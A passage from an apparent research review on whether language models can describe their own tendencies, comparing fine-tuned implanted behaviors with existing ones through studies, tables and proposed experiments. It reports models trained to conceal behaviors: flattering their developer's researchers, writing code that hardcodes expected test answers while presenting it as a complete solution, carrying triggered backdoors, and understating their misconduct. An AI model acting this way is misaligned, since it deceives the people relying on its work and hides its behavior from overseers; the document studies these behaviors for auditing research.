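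Reports can correlate strongly with the weights even if they capture only each weight's direction. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, reporting 50 for every positive weight and −50 for every negative one gives a correlation of 0.87. Getting the direction right for only 81% of attributes would still give a correlation of 0.54. For existing weights, a model can often guess the direction from common sense.

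Plunkett and colleagues could run a version of the missing control on their existing data. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both chose and reported for the same new agents, so they could test whether GPT-4o's reports fit its own choices better than they fit GPT-4o-mini's choices.

### The same test in open models

Atkinson and colleagues measured reports both before and after fine-tuning in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, so existing and implanted weights can be compared for the same agents. Before fine-tuning, every model except the smallest reported its weights better than chance, and larger models did better. The researchers suspect that common sense guides both the choices and the reports.

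After fine-tuning, models of every size chose almost as the researchers intended, with correlations of about 0.9, but only the 32B model's reports began to regain their original moderate accuracy. In this experiment, the models generally described their existing weights at least as well as the implanted ones, whereas GPT-4o described the implanted ones slightly better.

The 32B model did much better in a separate run, where its reports of implanted weights reached a correlation of 0.83. The researchers had tried 15 combinations of training settings and kept the one with the best average of choice accuracy and report accuracy. They did this because they needed a model that reported well to study how it did so, but it makes 0.83 a favorable result. Researchers cannot search for a favorable version of an existing tendency in the same way.

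In another search over 15 combinations of settings, some runs of Gemma-4 31B made accurate choices and had a report correlation of at least 0.8. All the other runs with accurate choices had a report correlation of 0.3 or lower. A researcher who trained only one model could therefore have found either a large advantage for implanted weights or none, depending on the settings.

The accuracy of the model's reports also depended on which layers the researchers trained. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, which process the text one after another. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, the model still learned to choose well, and its reports were much more accurate than when they trained every layer. Training only later layers gave a correlation that was around zero or negative. The researchers suggest that the model can put a preference into words only if the preference is available in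 an early enough layer.

Letting the model reason before answering helped too. Without reasoning, the 32B model's reports became much less accurate early in training and recovered later. With reasoning, they stayed fairly accurate throughout, although the researchers tested this in only one run.

### Does the report depend on the behavior?

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, point out that a model might report an implanted behavior accurately because fine-tuning changed its behavior and its self-description separately. For example, the training might make the model choose spacious condos for Macbeth and also make it more likely to say that Macbeth values space. The report would be accurate but not based on the process that makes the choices.

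Singh and colleagues consider the condo study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but they note that the model may be retrieving a stored fact about itself. They also note that an outsider can work out the weights by sampling the model's choices, as the study's researchers did.

An existing tendency and a model's report of it can also have a common cause. Text that leads a model to choose well-reviewed hotels may also teach it that people like well-reviewed hotels, and it could base its report on that. Other models were trained on similar text, so testing whether they predict the model's choices equally well could show that its report needed no special access to itself. The test would not show this for an implanted behavior if fine-tuning had given only one model a description of its own behavior. That model would predict itself better than others could, even if its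 report did not depend on its behavior.

Atkinson and colleagues tested whether a model's reports depend on the same parts of the network as its choices. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, using the same new agent's choices for both adapters in a pair. They attached one to the 32B checkpoint that reported its weights well and the other to the earlier checkpoint that did not. They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports. The average similarity between these two patterns was 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others, where 1 is an exact match.

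They checked this by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, then measuring the effect on the other task. Models with inaccurate reports needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as models with accurate reports to reproduce the same share of the adapter's effect. This suggests that accurate reports and choices depend on some of the same learned information. But the method only works on preferences stored in an adapter, so it can't yet be used to test existing preferences.

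Two implanted tendencies can also look alike in behavior but differ in how well the model describes them, depending on how researchers created them. Kocielnik and colleagues directly changed models' internal activity in experiments on risk-taking. Changes designed to make a model describe itself differently affected its self-reports in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and task, but affected its choices in none. Changes based on the model's own choices altered its behavior but had little effect on its self-reports. Changes based on task instructions often affected both.

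### Behaviors that were present before the adapter

Shenoy and colleagues tested whether an introspection adapter can make a model report a behavior it had before the adapter was trained. They used two AuditBench models. One gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats other people normally. The other, when given an impossible programming problem, writes code that just returns the answers the tests expect and presents it as a complete solution. Both had learned to conceal their behavior.

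In one condition, the researchers trained the adapter on copies of the original Llama model and then attached it to the models with the hidden behaviors. In the other, they made copies of an AuditBench model instead, gave each copy a further behavior, and trained an adapter to report only these further behaviors. They then attached this adapter to the AuditBench model itself.

| Condition | Share of answers stating the hidden behavior |
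|---|---|
| No adapter | 0% for both behaviors |
| Behavior added after the adapter's training | 22% and 26% |
| Behavior present throughout the adapter's training | 8% and 10% |

Researchers implanted the older behaviors in the last row too, by fine-tuning on examples. The experiment varies when the model acquired a behavior relative to the adapter's training, but not the behavior's origin. The lower rates in that row therefore don't show that models are worse at predicting tendencies from pretraining.

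The adapter may also have learned to leave out the older behavior. Every copy used in its training had that behavior, but none of the correct answers mentioned it, so training could have taught the adapter to report only how the copies differed. Shenoy and colleagues had thought this might happen, and were surprised that the rates stayed above zero.

The same problem would affect Llama's untargeted tendencies, because every copy of Llama shares them. An adapter trained on such copies may miss a tendency from pretraining even if the model could describe it. Including existing tendencies among the correct answers might help, but researchers would first have to discover and measure those tendencies.

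Two behaviors are a small sample, and the 0% baseline is easy to beat, given the concealment training and the adapter's tendency to invent behaviors. A better baseline would be how often the same adapter attributes these behaviors to a model that lacks them. The researchers also skipped the final stage of adapter training, so a fully trained adapter might do better.

### What a fair comparison has to match

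Comparing existing and implanted tendencies fairly means matching them on six features besides origin. None of the three studies matches all six and also tests tendencies from ordinary training:

| Feature | Plunkett and colleagues | Atkinson and colleagues | Shenoy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of behavior | Matched | Matched | Matched |
| Strength | Not matched | Not matched | Probably matched |
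| Breadth of situations | Matched | Matched | Matched |
| Question format | Matched | Matched | Same questions, different adapters |
| Guessability | Not matched | Not matched | Matched |
| Training against disclosure | Probably matched | Probably matched | Same concealment training, but one adapter may have learned to omit the behavior |
| Are the existing tendencies from ordinary training? | Yes | Yes | No |

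The kind of behavior matters because predicting attribute weights, rates and fixed habits requires different things of a model. For example, how well a model predicts its preference for large condos is hard to compare with how well it predicts how often it gives in to users.

Researchers need to measure the strength of both implanted and existing tendencies, since fine-tuning on a behavior doesn't guarantee that the model will show it. Some of Shenoy and colleagues' models, trained on data in which only 6% to 15% of examples had the behavior, never showed it when tested. Weak tendencies are also harder to measure, which lowers the noise ceiling. Suppose a model's reports would correlate at 0.55 with both implanted and existing weights if the weights were measured perfectly. With measurement reliabilities of 0.95 for implanted weights and 0.70 for existing ones, the observed correlations would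 be 0.55 × √0.95 ≈ 0.54 and 0.55 × √0.70 ≈ 0.46, which match the figures for GPT-4o. These reliabilities are invented, but the example shows that measurement error alone could produce the whole difference.

A behavior that appears in almost every conversation is simpler for a model to report than one that depends on the topic. The implanted behavior should therefore cover a similar range of situations to the existing tendency it is compared with, and vary similarly across them.

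When researchers compare implanted and existing tendencies, they should use the same question wording, allow the same amount of reasoning, and average the same number of answers. The number of answers matters because averaging more of them reduces random variation. Plunkett and colleagues averaged 10 reports per agent, while Atkinson and colleagues averaged 24, even though the two studies are closely related.

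Researchers can make implanted and existing tendencies equally easy to guess by implanting behaviors that people could predict from common sense, or by choosing existing tendencies that they could not. Otherwise, they need to measure how well an outsider can guess each tendency, for example with the generic-subject question. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test items, this question did about as well as questions about the model itself, but it should do much worse for an implanted behavior that outsiders can't guess.

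Training against disclosure can lower the score for existing tendencies too, because ordinary chat models may have learned to deny having preferences or to deny any misconduct. Testing harmless behaviors that models have not learned to deny would reduce this problem. Researchers who study misconduct should check whether the model denies both the existing and the implanted behavior even when it has neither.

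Researchers should test several fine-tuning runs and decide in advance which ones to include in the results. If they choose the run with the most accurate self-reports, they will overstate how well models typically describe implanted behaviors.

### Subtracting results from separate studies

Subtracting one study's result for untargeted tendencies from another study's result for implanted behaviors often gives a meaningless number, because the scores use different units. For example, the 22% for a hidden behavior is a share of answers, while the 0.54 for attribute weights is a correlation.

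Two correlations can also differ even when the reports are equally accurate. Suppose a model's reports differ from the true values by random errors with a standard deviation, or typical size, of 20 points. If the true values themselves have a standard deviation of 40 points, the correlation is 40 / √(40² + 20²) ≈ 0.89. If their standard deviation is only 10 points, the correlation is 10 / √(10² + 20²) ≈ 0.45. Plunkett and colleagues drew their implanted weights from the whole scale, so the weights have a standard deviation of about 58 points, while existing tendencies often vary much less.

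The results also depend on the choice of scenarios. Adding scenarios with an obvious answer weakened the relationship that Taubenfeld and colleagues measured, although the models and ratings were the same.

The difference between scores for implanted and existing tendencies therefore depends heavily on which studies a researcher compares. GPT-4o scored 0.54 on implanted weights. Subtracting Blandfort and Pawar's +0.04 for forecasts from a description gives 0.50, which suggests that models describe implanted behaviors far better than existing ones. Subtracting their best result for untrained models' forecasts of the acquiescence gap, +0.76, gives −0.22, which suggests the opposite. In the condo study, which used the same questions and scale for both kinds of tendency, the difference for GPT-4o was 0.08.

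## Why accuracy about existing tendencies might be low

Models often predict their existing tendencies poorly, whether or not they do better with implanted ones. Five explanations fit some of the results. Narrow fine-tuning may change a model in an unusually simple way that ordinary training does not. Training may not reward models for learning about their own habits. How often a model does something may not be represented in any single computation. Models may know their tendencies but repeat the self-description that developers trained into them. Finally, there may be little for models to know. Some of these explanations would make existing tendencies harder to describe than implanted ones, while others would affect both equally.

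### One simple change behind an implanted behavior

A model trained on a lot of text already has an internal representation of risk. Fine-tuning it on risky choices may simply strengthen that representation, which would change both its choices and how it describes itself. A habit that formed gradually during pretraining may not involve a shared change of this kind, so the model's description of itself may not reflect the habit.

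Wang and colleagues found a change of this kind in Gemma 3 12B. They trained an adapter on one layer and recorded what it added to the model's internal activity at 40 points, half in a training example and half in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions nearly always lay along the same line, so the adapter did much the same thing regardless of the text. In a model trained to avoid risk, the words most closely associated with this direction included "cautious" and "lowering".

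They then tried a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers v that researchers add to the activity h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. With the right vector and no adapter, the original model described its attitude to risk at least as accurately as the fine-tuned one did.

Bozoukov and colleagues extended this to insecure code and the word game. They also tested a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind. A layer that normally turns its input x into Wx instead produces

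Wx + b(a · x),

where a and b are trained lists of numbers. Because a · x is a single number, the adapter can change how far it pushes the activity but always pushes along b. These are the shares of answers that fit the implanted behavior:

| Method | Risky choices | Insecure code | Word game, "ring" | Word game, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger adapter on all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
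| Rank-1 adapter on the best single layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Steering vector extracted from an adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Steering vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The vectors for risky choices and insecure code were almost unrelated, and each still worked after the researchers removed any overlap with the other. The experiments therefore don't provide evidence of a general mechanism for self-knowledge. A vector that promotes "risk" would make "risk" a likely answer to "risk or safety?" even if the model had no information about its choices.

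Ordinary training seems to leave no trace comparable to that of narrow fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with those of the originals on the first few words of unrelated web text. An AI agent that saw the differences and could send the models five prompts identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that didn't see them did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. Chat training left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data also removed most of the trace, though it sometimes weakened what the model learned. However, a model may be unable to report a trace that an outsider can read.

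The backdoor experiment is evidence against the idea that a simple change is enough for accurate self-report. A single steering vector made Gemma take risks only when the trigger was present, but Gemma's answers about having a backdoor were worse than the original model's. A simple change also doesn't easily explain the condo study, because its training data implied 500 different weights and one direction is unlikely to represent them all. GPT-4o still reported those weights with moderate accuracy, and it reported its existing weights almost as well.

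Kutsyk and Zieliński suggest that a simple change sometimes fails to produce a report because the direction behind the behavior may be active while the model shows the behavior but not while it answers questions about itself. When they trained their adapter to keep a random direction active instead, the correct reports disappeared. If their explanation is right, a preference for risk that applies everywhere would be easy for a model to report, while a backdoor would be hard. The advantage of implanted behaviors would then depend partly on how many of them apply in every conversation.

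### No reward for predicting oneself

Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce the average of

−log P(next token | preceding text).

Most pretraining text came from other writers, so knowing its own habits would hardly help a model predict it. Preference training and reinforcement learning score a response within its own conversation. If a model says that it rarely gives in to pushback, the reward for that claim does not depend on whether the model gives in during other conversations. Blandfort and Pawar point out that pretraining does supply a lot of text about AI assistants. A model can learn from this text how such systems tend to behave without learning which tendencies are its own.

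If the main obstacle is a lack of training in self-prediction, models should predict themselves badly at first and improve with training, and they usually do. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked Qwen3-8B whether removing the hint would change its answer, and to what. The untrained model was completely right in 8.9% of cases, and a trained copy in 83.4%. The untrained model predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6% of cases, but it changed in about half.

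Standard training objectives don't reward a model for reporting either its existing tendencies or implanted behaviors, yet models sometimes report implanted behaviors well. The lack of reward can explain low accuracy in general, but it can't explain a gap between existing and implanted tendencies unless the two also differ in some other way.

Some ability to report internal states also develops without a reward for it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* investigated why OLMo could detect inserted concepts only after preference training. The researchers trained the version from before that stage on 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It then claimed to detect a concept 14.4 percentage points more often when one had been inserted than when none had. After training on the preferred responses alone, it claimed to detect a concept 13.5 points *less* often when one had been inserted.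 The ability didn't depend on any particular subject matter in the training data, so it seems to be a side effect of learning to favor one response over another.

Adding a reward for self-prediction does not solve the problem in general either. Blandfort and Pawar's training on behavioral records improved forecasts of similar behaviors but transferred poorly to others. That training was very narrow, though, and nobody has yet rewarded self-prediction across as wide a range of tasks as ordinary post-training covers.

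### No single computation that contains the rate

A model produces each token in one *forward pass*, a single run through its layers. When a user objects to an answer about contract law, the passes that produce the reply determine whether the model gives in. If Pᵢ is the probability that it gives in during conversation i, its rate over n conversations is

R = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / n.

Blandfort and Pawar suspect that models can't read out R directly, because each Pᵢ depends on processing a different conversation. A model would need to have a stored summary or simulate many conversations at once.

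The results for capability fit this well. When models forecast their own accuracy from a subject's name and description, their forecasts correlated with their measured accuracy at only +0.06. When they saw the exact questions, the correlation was +0.43. Using other models' measured accuracy as the forecast gave +0.83, so there was a strong pattern to predict.

Models should do better with facts about a single pass, and Li and colleagues found that they do, at least after training. The first task used features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that respond to a certain kind of text, such as names of cities. They inserted a feature into another copy of the model as if it were a word, and trained the copy to describe the text that activates the feature. In the second task, they replaced part of a model's activity on "Paris is the capital of" with its activity on "Rome is the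 capital of", and trained the copy to predict the effect on the answer. The third task was the one with hints. For each task, they also trained a different model on the same examples for comparison.

| Task | Trained copy of the same model | Different model |
|---|---|---|
| Describing features of Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 out of 100 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Predicting the effect of replacing Qwen3-8B's activity | 64.0% correct | 54.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
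| Predicting the effect of removing a hint on Qwen3-8B | 83.4% correct | 58.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) |

These advantages are far clearer than the self-advantage of 0.02 in correlation that Blandfort and Pawar found for rates. The result for hints also contrasts with *Would this change your answer?*, which trained the same two models to predict reactions to edited prompts and found no advantage for self-prediction. That study asked about changes in how often a behavior appeared across many full responses, while Li and colleagues asked about the single most likely next token. If models can report only what one forward pass contains, the self-advantage should be larger for the next-token question.

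The comparison with rates is not entirely fair, because Li and colleagues trained their models and most of the rate forecasts came from untrained ones. A model's close relatives also share its advantage, which seems to come from having similar internal representations. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative, scored 77.0 on Llama-3.1-8B's features, and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.1.

Lindsey tested whether models can report a state present in the current forward pass without being trained to do so. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activity on "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity on the same request with other words. Lindsey then added the vector to the model's activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials,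 and it never claimed to detect one in 100 trials where no vector was added. The vectors did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making it agreeable.

An internal state can cause an accurate report, but it usually doesn't. When Lindsey added a vector for a concept and asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. A model is probably even less likely to report a habit accurately, because Lindsey's vector was active while the model answered, whereas whatever makes a model give in on legal questions may not be active when someone asks about its habits.

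Models can report attribute weights accurately, perhaps because they use those weights in each relevant choice. A model choosing between two condos has to weigh ceiling height somehow, so the weight may be present in every forward pass that makes such a choice. The rate at which a model gives in to users also applies across many responses, but it doesn't have to be present in any single pass. If this distinction is right, part of the apparent gap comes from comparing rates with simpler behaviors.

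### Trained self-presentation

Developers train assistants in how to talk about themselves, which could hide information that a model has. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) compared how 115 models describe themselves, using about 40 conversations with each. In each conversation, the model first gave the creative writing prompt it would choose for its own enjoyment. It then responded to that prompt, described the quality of its thinking and rated that thinking on 16 scales, such as "automatic" to "intentional". Other language models judged whether the model denied having preferences or experience in its answers.

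Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and experience in 18.0%. The differences between developers were much larger. Qwen 3.5 models made these denials in 82% to 95% of conversations at both stages, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5% of conversations but experience in 85%.

Differences this large between developers are good evidence that training shapes self-reports, although DeTure inferred the training from the models' answers rather than observing it. The differences don't show that the denials are false. DeTure calls the denials misrepresentation because models that deny having preferences still pick prompts, but a model will pick something whenever a user asks it to. The study measures whether a model's statements are consistent, but has no independent measure of experience. It also didn't test whether models that deny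 having experience are worse at forecasting their behavior.

Better evidence of hidden information comes from experiments with inserted concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the *refusal direction*, a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals, from Gemma3-27B raised detection of inserted concepts from 10.8% to 63.8% and false detections from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that normally denied any insertion. A signal of the inserted concept was clear in the model's middle layers but faded in the final layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% and its false detections by only 0.6 percentage points.

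Implanted behaviors can be similarly easy to bring out. Shenoy and colleagues found that a rank-1 introspection adapter on a single layer of Qwen3-14B achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. An adapter this small probably can't contain much information about many different behaviors, which supports their view that the models already had that information.

The evidence is weaker for existing tendencies. Models understate their misconduct when asked about themselves, but the list experiment, which let them admit to a behavior indirectly, did not produce accurate forecasts.

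Self-presentation can easily explain forecasts that are too low. It could also explain wrong rankings, but only if a model suppresses some answers more than others. Halving every forecast would leave the ranking intact. Suppose instead that a model gives in to users in 10% of cases in arithmetic, 30% in history and 50% in law, knows these rates, and reports

forecast = known rate × (1 − s),

with a suppression s of 0 in arithmetic, 0.5 in history and 0.9 in law, where giving in would look worst. Its forecasts would be 10%, 15% and 5%, and their correlation with its behavior would be −0.5. The models that forecast the least sycophancy in the subjects where they gave in most may be doing something like this.

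Concealment can't explain inaccurate rankings of harmless tendencies. A model has little reason to hide that it is better at marketing than at law, yet forecasts of capability based on a description were nearly useless. Models also failed to find where their own house-price judgments change, which they also have little reason to hide.

### Little to know

A tendency that all models share can explain why asking a model about "you" works no better than asking it about AI systems in general. It can't explain low accuracy, because a model could predict a shared tendency from general knowledge. Asking about "you" also had no clear advantage on DiscrimEval, even though much of the variation between conditions there was specific to one model.

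Instability is a better explanation of low accuracy. If a behavior changes with the wording of the prompt, a description of the situation isn't enough to predict how often the behavior occurs, even for a model with perfect information about its own tendencies. Many stated values look unstable in this way, since models often decline to rank them when allowed to. The noise ceiling accounts for chance variation between samples, but not for variation caused by wording.

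Blandfort and Pawar provide a rough check of how stable models' behavior is. When they ran models on new scenarios written from the descriptions, the models' behavior correlated with their behavior in the original evaluations at only +0.14. A model that knew exactly how it would act in the new scenarios would therefore have predicted the original results only slightly better than models did from a description (+0.04). For capability, the correlation between new and original results was just +0.01, even though models largely agree on which subjects in the original test are hard. The new questions were probably poor copies of the originals, so the low +0.14 may be due more to the questions than to unstable behavior.

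Some stable tendencies are also hard for models to report. In Mayne and colleagues' income task, the point where Llama's answer changed was fairly stable across wordings, but Llama couldn't find it.

If instability is the main reason for low accuracy about existing tendencies, models should be more accurate about implanted ones, because researchers usually choose to implant strong, consistent behaviors. This gap should disappear when the existing tendencies are equally consistent.

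### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Most of these explanations can be true together. Training that never rewards self-prediction does not push a model to combine its many separate decisions into an estimate of how often it behaves a certain way. Narrow fine-tuning may accidentally create a usable summary of a tendency, because the direction it adds can be active in every response.

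Self-presentation is harder to combine with the other explanations, because a model can't withhold information it doesn't have. If the model never represented the rates for a given tendency, or there was no stable tendency, self-presentation can't be the main cause of a wrong ranking in that case. But a model could withhold information about one tendency and lack it for another, and trained denials could also lower forecasts that were already uninformative.

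No published study fully separates any two of the explanations. These experiments would help:

| Explanations | Experiment | How to interpret the result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple change or no reward | Implant a behavior with and without unrelated training data, at equal strength, and ask both models about it | Worse reports with mixed data favor the simple change; equally poor reports favor the missing reward |
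| Simple change or no single computation | Use narrow fine-tuning to implant different rates of giving in for different subjects | Accurate forecasts favor the simple change; poor forecasts favor the lack of a single computation |
| Simple change or self-presentation | Implant a behavior with and without unrelated data, then remove the refusal direction from both models | A lasting difference in their reports favors the simple change; if it disappears, self-presentation caused it |
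| Simple change or little to know | Compare implanted behaviors with existing ones that are equally strong, stable and unusual | A remaining gap favors the simple change; no gap favors little to know |
| No reward or no single computation | Train a model to predict many kinds of single responses and rates, then test it on new kinds | Improvement on both favors the missing reward; improvement only on single responses favors the lack of a single computation |
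| No reward or self-presentation | Remove the refusal direction without giving the model feedback on its accuracy | Better rankings favor self-presentation; improvement only after feedback favors the missing reward |
| No reward or little to know | Have another model forecast the tendency from a long record of behavior under other wordings | Success means that there was something to learn; failure favors little to know |
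| No single computation or self-presentation | Ask about harmless rates and embarrassing single responses | Errors mainly on the rates favor the lack of a single computation; errors mainly on the embarrassing responses favor self-presentation |
| No single computation or little to know | Let the model answer many prompts of the kind described and count its answers before it forecasts | Accurate forecasts favor the lack of a single computation; inaccurate ones favor little to know |
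| Self-presentation or little to know | Ask about stable and unstable tendencies, with and without the refusal direction | Improvement after removal favors self-presentation; errors only on unstable tendencies favor little to know |

Several of these experiments alter the model, which can also alter the behavior. Removing the refusal direction made Gemma3-27B less coherent when the researchers inserted concepts at high strength, and it could plausibly make a model more willing to misbehave. Researchers would need to measure each tendency again after the change, as they would after fine-tuning on behavioral records.
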